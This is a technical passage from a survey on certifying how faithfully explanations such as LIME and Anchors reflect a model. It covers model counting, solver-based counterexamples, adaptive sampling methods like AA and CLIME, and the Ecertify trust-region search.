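Testing on a fresh sample can also require far fewer examples than the PAC bound. Once the analyst has fixed a tree, agreement with the model on all of 11 fresh random examples establishes a fidelity of at least 0.80 with 90% confidence. The PAC bound is more useful when data are too scarce to set any aside.

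Testing surrogates until one passes raises the chance of accepting a bad one, even if each test uses a fresh sample. Hong and colleagues refine each rejected automaton and test the new version on a new sample, so their procedure has this problem. The remedy is again to divide δ, here among the permitted attempts. With up to ten attempts, the fidelity test requires 1,060 sequences per attempt, but Hong and colleagues used 600 in their experiments, the number required when only one attempt is allowed.

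### Requirements for a certified score

| Requirement | What the certificate must state | Example that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The version that makes the decisions | A proof about an averaged copy of the classifier |
| Explanation | The saved surrogate or rule | "LIME's explanation", which can change between runs |
| Neighbourhood | The distribution of inputs and any constraints | A fidelity of 0.90 with no sampler named |
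| Target | Average fidelity, failing share or every input | 299 passed tests reported as "hard stability" |
| Tolerance | Its size, whether it is absolute or relative, and whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided | "0.98, accurate to 5%" |
| Failure probability | Its size, and how many attempts or certificates it covers | 5% per attempt, after ten attempts |
| Assumptions | How the analyst drew the sample, and whether the model's answers are noisy | A fresh-sample bound applied to the fitting sample |
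| Refusal | When the method returns no certificate | A method that gives every surrogate a score |
| Scope | One explanation or an average over many inputs | An explainer's average quoted to one applicant |

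## Counting agreement from a logical encoding of the model

An analyst who can see a model's weights can sometimes measure an explanation's fidelity without sampling inputs at random. In 2019, Narodytska and colleagues did this for rules produced by Anchors. They translated the model into a logical formula and counted the inputs on which the model gives the explained prediction.

The formula joins three parts with "and". One part describes the model, by linking the input features to a variable s for the predicted class. Another states the anchor's conditions, and the last defines which inputs are valid. A solution is a choice of values that makes the whole formula true, so each solution is a valid input that satisfies the rule, together with the class the model gives it. The rule's precision is then a ratio of two counts:

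precision = (solutions with the explained class) ÷ (all solutions)

### A three-feature example

Suppose a very simple lending model uses three yes/no features: whether the applicant has a steady job (J), has had a loan before (L), and has missed a payment on an earlier loan (M). The model approves everyone who has a steady job and has not missed a payment. The rule to be tested is "steady job, therefore approved". Nobody can miss a payment on a loan they never had, so an input is valid only if M implies L. With s meaning "approved", the formula is

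(s ↔ (J ∧ ¬M)) ∧ J ∧ (M → L)

where ↔ means "exactly when", ∧ "and", ¬ "not" and → "implies". The rule fixes J, which leaves four combinations of the other two features.

| Loan before | Missed payment | Valid | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Approve |
| Yes | No | Yes | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Reject |
| No | Yes | No | Reject |

The formula has three solutions, and the model approves in two of them, so the precision is 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67. Without the condition on valid inputs, all four rows would count and the precision would be 0.50.

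### Turning a neural network into a formula

Narodytska and colleagues used binarized neural networks, in which the weights and the signals between neurons can only be −1 or 1. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold.

A neuron with three inputs can only have a total of −3, −1, 1 or 3. If its threshold is 0.4, it outputs 1 when the total is 1 or 3, which happens exactly when at least two of the three inputs have the same sign as their weights. This condition can be written with only "and", "or" and "not" using standard methods. The last layer produces two ordinary numbers, but the prediction depends only on which is larger, so one yes/no variable can represent the prediction.

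### Counting solutions approximately

The formula has many more variables than the model has features, because it also includes variables for the neurons and intermediate steps. A SAT solver, a program that searches for a solution to a logical formula, can often find one quickly by ruling out many combinations at once. Counting all the solutions, known as model counting, is much harder. The problem is #P-complete, and a fast method for it would also make it possible to quickly solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a large family that includes the search for a single solution.

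Narodytska and colleagues therefore used ApproxMC, a program that estimates the number of solutions. It adds random conditions to the formula, such as "an even number of these variables are true", and each condition removes about half of the solutions. Once few enough are left, a solver lists them all, and the program doubles their number once for each condition added. For example, if a formula has 1,048,576 solutions, about 64 should remain after 14 conditions. If the solver finds 60, the estimate is 60 × 2¹⁴ = 983,040, which is about 6% too low. The program repeats this with new conditions and takes the median estimate.

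If F is the true number of solutions and C the estimate, ApproxMC guarantees that

P( F ÷ (1 + ε) ≤ C ≤ (1 + ε) · F ) ≥ 1 − δ

The tolerance ε is relative. The probability comes from the random conditions, since the program doesn't sample inputs. ApproxMC can also count only the possible values of the input features, ignoring the variables for neurons. This gives the same count, because the input determines all the other variables in this encoding, and it makes the program much faster.

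### The test of Anchors

Narodytska and colleagues trained a network on each of three datasets used in the original Anchors paper. The datasets cover income (Adult), loans on the Lending Club website (lending), and people released from prison in North Carolina (recidivism). Each network had three internal blocks and an output block, with about 25 neurons per layer.

For each dataset, they generated anchors for 300 random test inputs with a required precision of 0.95. The precision reported for these rules averaged above 0.99. They then counted each rule's precision twice, first over all inputs that satisfy the rule and then over only those that also differ from the explained input in at most half of the remaining features. The table shows the average gap between the reported and the counted precision. A clause is one of the "or" statements that make up the formula.

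| Data | Variables | Clauses | Gap, all inputs | Gap, close inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 21,000 | 80,000 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Adult | 50,000 | 202,000 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Recidivism | 75,000 | 290,000 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The counted precision over all inputs therefore averaged roughly 0.86 for lending, 0.65 for adult and 0.74 for recidivism. Narodytska and colleagues concluded that Anchors' estimates are unrealistically high on several datasets. That conclusion depends on how accurate the counts were and on whether both methods measured the same thing.

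### How accurate the counts were

ApproxMC ran at its default settings, ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, so each count can be wrong by a factor of up to 1.8. Precision is a ratio of two counts, so it can be wrong by a factor of up to 1.8² = 3.24. A rule with a true precision of 0.99 could come out at 0.31 with both counts inside their guaranteed bounds. The confidence in this range is only 60%, because each count can fall outside its bounds with probability 0.2. The formal guarantee alone therefore doesn't establish that any of the average gaps is real.

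Narodytska and colleagues relied instead on earlier tests of ApproxMC, which found an error of 0.037, and they report similar accuracy in their own preliminary experiments. Two errors of that size in opposite directions change the ratio by 7.5%, so a true precision of 0.99 would be measured as 0.92 or higher. Five of the six gaps are clearly larger than this 0.07 difference. The sixth, 0.08 for lending inputs close to the original, is only slightly larger, but errors in both directions should mostly cancel in an average over 300 rules. The gaps are therefore probably not counting errors, although 0.037 is an observed error, not a proved limit.

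The same settings would have given a much stronger guarantee if the ratio had used a separate count of the exceptions, which are the solutions where the model gives another class. A rule with a precision of 0.99 has 99 agreements for each exception. An error by a factor of 3.24 would lower the estimate to about 31 agreements per exception at worst, which is a precision of 0.97. An estimate of 0.65 would then mean the true precision was at most 0.86, which rules out 0.95. The confidence would still be 60%, but raising it by choosing a smaller δ only requires more repetitions.

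Counting wasn't necessary for the unrestricted inputs. Narodytska and colleagues say that a sampling algorithm could have measured precision there very efficiently, and that they chose ApproxMC because it also handles constraints.

### Different distributions

A more serious problem is that the reported and the counted precision refer to different distributions. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the features in the rule fixed and take all the others together from a single row of a validation dataset. Seldon's Alibi library, which implements their method, also takes the other features from real data. Common combinations therefore come up more often than rare ones, whereas the count gives every valid combination the same weight.

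This can produce a large gap even if neither method makes an error. In the three-feature example, suppose that 60% of past applicants with steady jobs never had a loan, 35% had one and paid on time, and 5% missed a payment. The rule "steady job, therefore approved" then has a precision of 0.95 on the distribution that Anchors uses. The count gives 0.67 because it treats the 5% as a third of the cases.

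Results in the original Anchors paper suggest that much of the gap arises in this way. Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors for three other types of model on held-out real cases from the same three datasets. Average precision was about 96% on adult, between 93% and 96% on recidivism, and between 97% and nearly 100% on lending. If anchors for the binarized networks did equally well on real cases, Anchors' figure of 0.99 for adult would be about 0.03 too high, not 0.34. This evidence is only indirect because the models were different. A direct test would run Anchors with uniform sampling on the same networks and compare its estimates with the counts, but neither paper includes one.

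The experiment shows that these rules often fail on combinations that are rare or absent in the data, which matters to someone who expects unusual inputs. It doesn't establish that Anchors misestimates precision on the distribution it samples from.

### Searching for a single counterexample

A logical encoding can also be used to look for a single exception to a rule, which is easier than counting them all. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva did this for boosted trees in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019). A boosted tree model has several small decision trees for each class, and each tree adds a number to its class's score. The model predicts the class with the highest total.

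The encoding represents each path through a tree as an implication. In a toy model that classifies animals, an animal with a tail gets −0.0547 from one tree, and one without a tail gets 0.0079. Further equations add up the scores. A solver that handles both logic and arithmetic then looks for an input that satisfies the explanation but receives another class.

Anchors explained the toy model's classification of a pit viper as a reptile with the rule that an animal with no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad in the same dataset also meets these conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. A rule that held for every possible animal needed six conditions, including a tail and no legs.

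For the main experiment, they trained models with 50 trees per class and explained every distinct input in five datasets, including compas (reoffending by criminal defendants) and german (credit risk). They called an explanation "optimistic" if the solver found a counterexample, and "pessimistic" if the solver found none but the explanation still held without some of its features. In the table, these are "wrong" and "redundant".

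| Data | Inputs | LIME wrong | Anchors wrong | LIME redundant | Anchors redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5,579 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Lending | 4,414 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Compas | 778 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| German | 1,000 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 14.6% | 0.2% |

### Judging local explanations globally

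LIME and Anchors make local explanations, but the solver searched the whole input space. Ignatiev and colleagues themselves say it is not surprising that most local explanations fail such a test.

This reply is convincing for LIME, which fits a linear function near one input. Its top features are not meant to guarantee the class anywhere. Ignatiev and colleagues treated these features as if they were a rule, and set their number to match an explanation they had already proved sufficient. On the german data, these provably sufficient explanations averaged nine features, while anchors averaged 2.2, so LIME's lower error rate there is not evidence that it is the better explainer.

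An anchor, on the other hand, is meant to apply wherever its conditions hold, so searching all such inputs is reasonable. The test is still unfair to Anchors, because Anchors requires a precision of only 0.95, which allows one exception in 20, while the solver rejects a rule for one exception among billions of inputs. Even with a failure rate of 99.7%, every one of those rules could have a precision above 0.95.

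Finding no counterexample to an anchor is much more informative than finding one, because it shows that the anchor's precision is exactly 1 under any distribution. On the lending dataset, 97% of the anchors had no counterexample. For binarized networks on the same dataset, the counted precision averaged only about 0.86, so the quality of an anchor evidently depends a lot on the model it explains.

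Some of the counterexamples may also be impossible inputs. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), who include all three of the 2019 critics, acknowledge in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* that formal methods check combinations of feature values that never occur in practice. A solver could, for example, reject a rule because of an unmarried husband. The researchers therefore extracted if-then rules from the training data, such as "if husband, then married", and required the solver to obey them. The measured correctness of LIME, SHAP and Anchors improved, in some cases significantly. Provably sufficient explanations also became shorter, and for boosted trees on the adult dataset their average size fell from 5.0 features to 2.8.

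The extracted rules averaged more than 99% accuracy on test data, but there were about 2,000 of them per dataset. A person who breaks any one of them counts as impossible, so together they may exclude far more than 1% of real people. As a partial remedy, Yu and colleagues list the rules that each explanation relied on so that someone can check them.

### Which models can be encoded

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) states the general requirement that the model can be written as constraints a solver can handle, which excludes models the analyst can only query. *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues, 2024) encodes linear classifiers that can decline to answer, and lists earlier work on decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, naive Bayes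 classifiers and neural networks. For its linear models, the proofs were up to 286 times faster than Anchors.

Large neural networks are much harder. The largest example here comes from *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025), which explains image classifiers by finding which pixels can change without changing the predicted class. Its proofs don't cover the whole input space, because each pixel may change only by a limited amount.

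| Model | Size | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binarized network | Three internal blocks, about 25 neurons per layer | Approximate count | Narodytska and colleagues |
| Binarized network | Layers of 64, 32, 24 and 2 neurons | Proof for all inputs that obey the extracted rules | Yu and colleagues |
| Boosted trees | 50 trees per class, each up to three levels deep | Proof for all inputs | Ignatiev and colleagues |
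| Convolutional image network | 230,000 activations, 17.2 million parameters | Proof for small changes to one image, with gaps | De Palma and colleagues |

The image network was also a favourable case, because its developers had trained it to be provably robust to small changes. Even so, explaining the prediction for one handwritten digit took 74 minutes on average in a test on only three images. The method proved about 327 of the 784 pixels irrelevant to the prediction within the permitted changes. For about 207 others, it found a change that altered the predicted class, and the solver ran out of time on the remaining 249 or so. A language model with eight billion parameters is more than 400 times as large as this network.

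Researchers have made progress by accepting longer explanations or by restricting the type of model. *FAME* (2026) reports formal explanations for a ResNet, a common type of image network, in a setting where exact methods take too long. These explanations may contain more features than necessary, and the method measures how far they could be from the shortest possible. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) covers networks that process each feature separately and add up the results, so the solver only handles small components. Both this paper and *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* say that current solvers can't handle state-of-the-art networks. The latter adds that an efficient exact method for finding the smallest sufficient explanation is unlikely to exist for general networks.

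Counting can't handle models that are too large for these proofs, because a count also shows whether any exceptions exist. If a formula is too hard for a solver to find one exception or prove that none exists, it is also too hard for a program like ApproxMC, which calls a solver many times. Analysts have to estimate fidelity by sampling for larger models and for any model they can only query.

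## Certifying average fidelity by adaptive sampling

For any surrogate, 738 independent draws give a score within 0.05 of the true fidelity with 95% confidence. No fixed number of draws can guarantee a relative tolerance for every surrogate. A relative tolerance of 10% allows an error of 0.09 if ρ is 0.90, but only 0.001 if ρ is 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality requires 228 draws in the first case and about 1.8 million in the second. An analyst who doesn't know ρ may therefore draw far too few samples for a poor surrogate or far more than a good one needs. Huber (2022) points out in *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables* that the formula for the sample size contains the mean the analyst is trying to estimate.

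### Counting agreements instead of draws

Dagum, Karp and colleagues (1995), in *An optimal algorithm for Monte Carlo estimation*, solved this problem by fixing the number of agreements instead of the number of draws. (The full journal version appeared in 2000.) Pradhan and Dagum (2013), in *Optimal Monte Carlo Estimation of Belief Network Inference*, applied the rule to networks of linked probabilities. They give the target number of agreements as

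k = 4(e − 2) · (1 + ε) · ln(2/δ) ÷ ε²

where e is about 2.718 and ε is a relative tolerance. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the target is 1,166. The analyst draws perturbations until the surrogate has agreed with the model 1,166 times, then divides 1,166 by the number of draws. This takes k/ρ draws on average, which is about 1,300 if ρ is 0.90 and 116,600 if ρ is 0.01. The sample grows as fidelity falls, and the analyst doesn't need to know ρ beforehand.

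The rule works because the number of draws from one agreement to the next has mean 1/ρ and variance (1 − ρ)/ρ², so its standard deviation is smaller than its mean. Over k agreements the fluctuations partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total number of draws is at most 1/√k of its mean, whatever ρ is. For 1,166 agreements this bound is 2.9%, so an error of 10% is more than three standard deviations from the mean.

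The target is very cautious, because these distributions imply that the rule misses the 10% tolerance in at most about 0.1% of runs, although δ allows 5%. *An unbiased estimate for the mean of a {0,1} random variable* (2013) introduced GBAS, a less wasteful method. It also stops after a fixed number of agreements, but it adds up a random waiting time for each draw instead of counting the draws. The relative error then has exactly the same distribution for every ρ, so the analyst can calculate the smallest sufficient target, which is about 385 agreements for the same tolerance and confidence.

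*Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (2007) claims that the proof of the original stopping rule has a significant gap. Such a gap hardly matters for class agreement, since the failure rate follows directly from the distribution of the number of draws. But the guarantee for numerical fidelity, where each draw can give any value between 0 and 1, depends on the general proof.

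### The AA algorithm

The stopping rule ignores how much the values vary. Dagum and colleagues therefore proposed a second method, AA, that estimates the variance before choosing the final sample size. In Pradhan and Dagum's version it has three steps:

1. Run the stopping rule with a tolerance of 50% and a failure probability of δ/3. Call the rough estimate r.
2. Calculate Υ = 8(e − 2) · ln(2/δ) ÷ ε² and draw Υε/r pairs of perturbations. Half the squared difference within a pair, averaged over all pairs, estimates the variance. Let v be this average or εr, whichever is larger.
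3. Draw another Υv/r² perturbations and report their average.

For ρ = 0.90, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first step takes about 92 draws, the second about 471 and the third about 236, or roughly 800 in total. Published descriptions of AA use different constants, so their totals differ. The table compares the approximate number of draws at 95% confidence.

| Method | ρ = 0.90, tolerance 10% | ρ = 0.01, tolerance 10% | ρ = 0.90, tolerance 1% |
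|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, if ρ were known | 228 | 1,844,000 | 22,800 |
| Stopping rule | 1,300 | 116,600 | 118,900 |
| GBAS | 430 | 38,500 | 42,700 |
| AA | 800 | 260,000 | 28,400 |

As *Empirical Bernstein Stopping* (Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert, 2008) explains, AA is "optimal" only in the sense that it never needs more than a constant multiple of the draws that any other method with the same guarantee needs. The constant can be large, and GBAS needs fewer draws than AA in two of the three columns.

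AA is much better suited to numerical fidelity than to class agreement, because numerical fidelity often varies little. If it averages 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05, AA needs about 7,200 draws for a 1% tolerance, compared with 28,400 for class agreement.

Low fidelity takes many draws to measure with any method, because a surrogate with ρ = 0.01 agrees with the model on average only once in 100 draws. Gajek, Niemiro and Pokarowski (2013) prove a lower limit on the number of draws needed when the success probability is small. It implies that achieving a typical relative error of 10% at ρ = 0.01 takes about 10,000 draws with any stopping rule.

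### Looking at the score after every draw

Some analysts stop sampling when the estimated standard error looks small enough. Bayer, Hoel and colleagues show in *On Non-Asymptotic Optimal Stopping Criteria in Monte Carlo Simulations* that a typical rule based on the sample variance is unreliable. For the lender's surrogate, 35% of ten-draw samples contain only agreements. In these cases the estimated standard error is zero, so the analyst stops with a perfect score.

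A valid rule divides the failure probability δ among all the looks. For example, the analyst can allow δ/(t(t + 1)) for look t, which gives δ/2 for the first look and δ/6 for the second. These amounts never add up to more than δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains ρ. Such a series of intervals is called a confidence sequence. The analyst can stop at any point, for any reason, and the current interval remains valid.

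The freedom to look after every draw has a price. With Hoeffding's inequality, the half-width after t draws becomes

√( ln(2t(t + 1)/δ) ÷ 2t )

and reaching 0.05 takes about 4,060 draws instead of 738. Looking only after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 draws reduces this to 1,600. In return, the analyst can stop early in clear cases. If the acceptance threshold θ is 0.80 and the true fidelity is 0.50, checking after every draw typically permits a rejection after about 70 draws.

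Mnih and colleagues divide δ the same way in their EBStop method, but replace Hoeffding's inequality with a bound whose width depends on the observed variance. AA has the better theoretical limit, yet it didn't beat EBStop in their main experiments, which they attribute to AA using some draws only for intermediate estimates. They ran each method 100 times per setting with ε = δ = 0.1, and no method ever missed the tolerance, so all of them were evidently drawing more than they needed.

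The same idea can speed up a comparison of explainers. In a "race", the analyst scores all candidates and drops one as soon as its upper limit falls below another's lower limit. Suppose three surrogates have fidelities of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.92, and the analyst allows up to 100,000 rounds. With Hoeffding's inequality, the analyst can drop the worst after about 320 rounds but needs about 81,500 to separate the other two. The variance-based inequality reduces the second figure to about 37,000.

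A test that continues until the interval lies entirely above or below θ may never finish if ρ equals θ. Shrotri and colleagues criticise an earlier method for verifying model fairness partly because it can fail to terminate.

### How CLIME adapts the method

Shrotri and colleagues built AA into a tool called CLIME, which generates explanations under logical constraints and certifies their fidelity. They saw two obstacles to using AA directly. It takes too many draws when fidelity is low, and it requires perfectly uniform samples, which can be impractical to generate under constraints.

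An analyst can sometimes avoid a special sampler by drawing from all combinations of feature values and discarding those that break the constraints. This works if most combinations are valid. But if the constraints fix 30 yes/no features, only about one draw in a billion is valid.

CLIME therefore uses samplers that work directly on the formula. If the formula has M solutions, a perfectly uniform sampler such as WAPS returns each with probability 1/M. WAPS first converts the formula into a form that makes counting easy, then chooses each variable's value with probability proportional to the number of solutions it leaves. UniGen3 adds random conditions, as ApproxMC does for counting, and picks a solution from the small group that remains. It is almost uniform, returning each solution with probability between 1/((1 + η)M) and (1 + η)/M for a sampler tolerance η. The computation required depends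 on the number and size of the sampler's queries to a SAT solver, which *On Almost-Uniform Generation of SAT Solutions* (Delannoy and Meel, 2022) analyses for this type of sampling.

Drawing more samples doesn't remove the sampler's error. If ρ is 0.90 and η is 0.05, Shrotri and colleagues' bound allows a long-run score from 0.857 to 0.945. The true range is much narrower, because the factor 1 + η also limits how far the share of disagreements can change. Here that share is 0.10, so it must stay between 0.095 and 0.105, and the long-run score must lie between 0.895 and 0.905.

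### The early check

CLIME first checks whether fidelity is high enough to deserve an exact estimate. The user supplies ε, δ and the acceptance threshold θ, which the paper writes as γ. The procedure is:

1. Calculate a safety margin, ν = min( ε + ε²/2 − θε/2, (ε − θε/2) ÷ (1 + ε/2) ).
2. Set the sample size to N = ln(1/δ) ÷ (2ν²), rounded up.
3. Draw N perturbations that satisfy the constraints, from a sampler with tolerance ε/2.
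4. Calculate the share on which surrogate and model agree.
5. If the share is θ or less, return "no certificate".
6. Otherwise, run an adapted version of AA, called AA′, and return its estimate.

The formula for ν comes from the sampler's error. With ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.8, surrogates with a fidelity of 0.70 or less should fail the check, and those with 0.90 or more should pass. An almost-uniform sampler with a tolerance of 0.05 can raise 0.70 to 0.735, which is 0.065 below the threshold, or lower 0.90 to 0.857, which is 0.057 above it. ν is the smaller of these two distances. With δ = 0.05, the one-sided Hoeffding formula gives 459 samples.

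A perfectly uniform sampler would leave a distance of 0.10 on both sides, and 150 samples would be enough. Even with the almost-uniform sampler, the narrower range based on disagreements would reduce the check to 204 samples.

If the surrogate passes, CLIME calls AA′ with two tolerances of 0.4ε, apparently one for the sampler and one for random error. With ε = 0.1, each is 0.04, so the two errors together can raise the estimate by at most 8.2% (1.04 × 1.04) or lower it by at most 7.7% (0.96 ÷ 1.04), within the promised 10%. The main paper leaves the details of AA′ to an appendix. If AA′ takes as many draws as Pradhan and Dagum's AA would with a tolerance of 0.04, a surrogate with ρ = 0.90 needs about 2,700 draws after the check.

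### What the theorem guarantees

CLIME's theorem has two parts:

- If ρ ≤ θ − ε, the procedure returns "no certificate" with probability at least 1 − δ.
- If ρ ≥ θ + ε, it returns an estimate with high probability, and the estimate lies between (1 − ε)ρ and (1 + ε)ρ with probability at least 1 − δ.

For θ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, the theorem gives no guarantee when fidelity is between 0.70 and 0.90. In practice the uncertain range is narrower. With uniform samples, a surrogate with fidelity 0.85 passes the check in more than 99% of runs, and one with fidelity 0.75 passes in fewer than 1%.

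The two stages can fail separately. A surrogate with a fidelity of 0.95 has at most a 5% chance of being wrongly refused and, if it passes, at most a 5% chance of an inaccurate estimate, so the total chance of error is up to about 10%. Halving δ in both stages brings the total back to 5% and increases the check from 459 samples to 565. A reader concerned only about inaccurate estimates can keep the original δ, because as long as AA′ draws fresh samples, the chance that CLIME reports a number outside the tolerance is at most 5%, even for a surrogate in the uncertain range.

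The theorem uses ε both as an absolute distance from the threshold and as a relative tolerance for the estimate, so a value that is reasonable as a tolerance can be too large as a distance when the threshold is low. Shrotri and colleagues give 0.1 as an example of a threshold below which nobody needs an exact score. At that threshold, with ε = 0.1, the theorem would guarantee a refusal only for surrogates that never agree with the model. Choosing ε = 0.02 avoids this problem, but the check then takes 4,233 samples.

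### When a fixed sample is enough

For high thresholds, a simpler method is enough if perfectly uniform samples are available. A fixed sample of 738 gives an absolute error of at most 0.05, which is no more than 10% of ρ when ρ is at least 0.50. An analyst who rejects everything below about 0.80 can use the same sample to apply the threshold and estimate fidelity, with a total failure probability of 5%.

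Adaptive sampling has a clearer advantage when the user also cares about low scores. A fixed sample that guarantees a relative tolerance of 10% down to ρ = 0.10 takes 18,445 draws for every surrogate. The stopping rule takes about 11,700 draws at ρ = 0.10 and 1,300 at ρ = 0.90. AA also has an advantage at tight tolerances, especially for numerical fidelity.

### The speed test

Shrotri and colleagues compared CLIME's certification procedure with ApproxMC on 150 benchmark binarized-network formulas from the earlier counting study of Anchors. Both tools gave the same form of guarantee, a relative tolerance with a failure probability.

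CLIME was faster on every benchmark, with a geometric mean speedup of 7.5 times. The geometric mean suits ratios; for speedups of 2 and 28 times, it is about 7.5. CLIME's advantage grew when the tolerance was tighter or the required confidence was higher.

This is good evidence that sampling gives such a guarantee faster for these networks. Sampling also works for models that nobody can encode as a formula, since CLIME needs only the constraints in logical form and can query the model. But the test measured running time, not how often the estimates were right. It also didn't include a fixed sample of 738, so it doesn't show how much of the speed comes from AA and how much from sampling instead of counting.

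### Limits of the certificate

CLIME defines the neighbourhood over yes/no features and fills in numerical values such as age at random. The model may approve a 34-year-old and reject a 19-year-old with the same yes/no features. The certificate covers only the average agreement over these random values and does not guarantee agreement at every age. Shrotri and colleagues suggest richer constraint languages as future work, once samplers for them have matured.

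Sampling time depends on the constraints as well as the number of draws. If the model answers in a millisecond but the sampler takes a second to find each valid input, 3,000 samples take 50 minutes, nearly all of it in the sampler. If the model is slow or expensive to query, the queries take most of the time or money instead.

A relative guarantee on agreement also gives only a loose estimate of a low disagreement rate. The analyst can instead count disagreements and run the stopping rule until the surrogate has disagreed with the model 1,166 times. For a surrogate that is wrong on 2% of inputs, this takes about 58,300 draws and estimates the disagreement rate to within a tenth of its value. If the surrogate is never wrong, the rule never stops, so the analyst needs to set a maximum number of draws in advance.

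An accurate fidelity score also does not expose a model built to deceive explainers. Shrotri and colleagues tested an attack in which a classifier uses race for inputs that look real and a harmless feature for inputs that look artificial. LIME's perturbations nearly always look artificial, so LIME ranked the harmless feature as most important in all 200 explanations. The surrogate may still match the model well on those perturbations.

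Keeping perturbations close to real cases did help. On data about reoffending, CLIME named race as the top feature in 60% of explanations when perturbations could differ from each of three neighbouring cases in at most two features. When the limit was five or more, the harmless feature was on top almost every time. A large shift like this is a warning sign, since the top features of an ordinary classifier changed very little as this limit changed.

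### Guarantees in more recent work

Several later methods attach guarantees to explanations without using AA. Jin and colleagues, who proposed stability certificates in 2025, calculate a fixed sample size from Hoeffding's inequality. Hong and colleagues tested each surrogate on 600 sequences. Koriche and colleagues search for short rules using a set of samples from the model, with a PAC-style guarantee, and report that their method outperforms Anchors on a range of datasets.

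*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) lets the user set the fidelity in advance. It looks for parts of an image that are sufficient to reproduce the model's prediction at a chosen confidence level. It uses conformal prediction, which relies on separate calibration examples to determine how conservative the explanations should be. The standard conformal guarantee holds on average over new inputs. At a level of 90%, about one explanation in ten may fail to reproduce the prediction, and the user can't tell from the guarantee which ones fail.

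Common software has only partly adopted adaptive sampling. Anchors uses it to choose between rules, and ModelOriented's package uses it to make Shapley values more precise, but neither returns a two-sided certificate of fidelity. LIME and SHAP still start from a default number of samples.

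## Certifying that an explanation holds throughout a region

A certificate of average fidelity doesn't identify the inputs on which a surrogate fails. With a trust region, the user can at least check whether a new applicant falls inside the area where the explanation should hold.

Dhurandhar and colleagues look for the largest such area around an explained input x₀, given a surrogate fitted there and a threshold θ. With fidelity measured as one minus the gap between the two outputs, the task is to find the largest w for which

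fidelity(x) ≥ θ at every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ w in every feature i

These points form a cube centred on x₀ with half-width w. For a 40-year-old applicant with an income of 50 (in thousands of dollars), w = 5 covers ages from 35 to 45 and incomes from 45 to 55. With numerical features, the cube contains infinitely many points, so queries cannot check them all. If the surrogate is a constant, the task is to prove that the model's output barely changes near one input. Adversarial robustness researchers, who study small input changes that cause a model to make mistakes, have worked on this problem for years.

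### How Ecertify sizes the cube

The method, called Ecertify, needs only queries to the model. The user chooses a starting cube, the number of cubes to try (Z) and the largest number of queries per cube (Q). Dhurandhar and colleagues give these steps:

1. Check x₀ itself. If fidelity there is below θ, stop and return −1.
2. Search the current cube for a violation, which is a point with fidelity below θ.
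3. If the search finds none, accept the cube and try a larger one. Double the half-width, or go halfway to the cap from step 4 if that is smaller.
4. If the search finds a violation, take the worst point found and measure its distance from x₀ in each feature. The smallest of these distances that exceeds the last accepted half-width becomes a cap on all later cubes. Next, try the half-width midway between the last accepted one and the cap.
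5. After Z cubes, return the largest accepted half-width.

When the cube grows, Ecertify queries only the new outer layer, because it has already accepted the inside.

Suppose there are two features, x₀ is at (0, 0) and the starting half-width is 1. The search finds its worst violation at (0.9, 0.3), so the cap is 0.3, the smaller of the two coordinate distances. The next cube has a half-width of 0.15. If no more violations are found, the following half-widths are 0.225 and 0.2625, and the result approaches 0.3. This cap is lower than necessary, because a point is outside a cube if any one of its coordinates is, so any half-width below 0.9 would exclude this violation. Using the smallest distance matters a great deal in the experiments.

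### Three ways to search for a violation

The uniform search draws Q points at random from the cube. The other two searches first draw some random centres and then make most of their queries close to those centres.

The incremental search runs in about log₂ Q rounds and divides the queries equally among them. With Q = 1,000, there are about 10 rounds of about 100 queries each. The first round puts 50 queries around each of two centres, the second puts 25 around each of four, and so on. The search therefore moves gradually from a few dense clusters to many sparse ones.

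The adaptive search also works in rounds, but within a round it drops the less promising centres. With eight centres and 100 queries, it makes four queries around each centre and keeps the four centres with the lowest fidelity nearby. It then makes eight queries around each of these, keeps two, and makes 16 queries around each of the remaining two. All three searches reject the cube if they find a violation.

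### The bound and its unknowns

Write f* for the lowest fidelity anywhere in the cube, and F(v) for the share of the cube where fidelity is v or less. A uniform query finds a point within ε of the minimum with probability F(f* + ε). The chance that Q independent queries all miss such points is (1 − F(f* + ε))^Q, which is at most exp(−Q·F(f* + ε)). So the lowest fidelity found is within ε of the true minimum with probability at least

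1 − exp(−Q · F(f* + ε))

If the true minimum is more than ε below θ, the search rejects the cube with at least this probability. The other two searches have bounds of the same form, except that F describes the points around their best centre instead of the whole cube.

With 1,000 queries, the bound is 0.99995 if the near-worst points fill 1% of the cube, 0.63 if they fill 0.1%, and 0.095 if they fill 0.01%. The bound holds for any model, but the user doesn't know F or f* and so can't tell which case applies.

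Dhurandhar and colleagues therefore estimate both. They approximate F by kernel density estimation, which fits a smooth curve to the sampled fidelities. In place of f*, they use either the lowest fidelity found or θ. The lowest fidelity found is never below f*, so they describe the resulting bound as somewhat optimistic. They call θ the conservative choice, but it is conservative only if fidelity is at least θ throughout the cube, which the search is supposed to establish.

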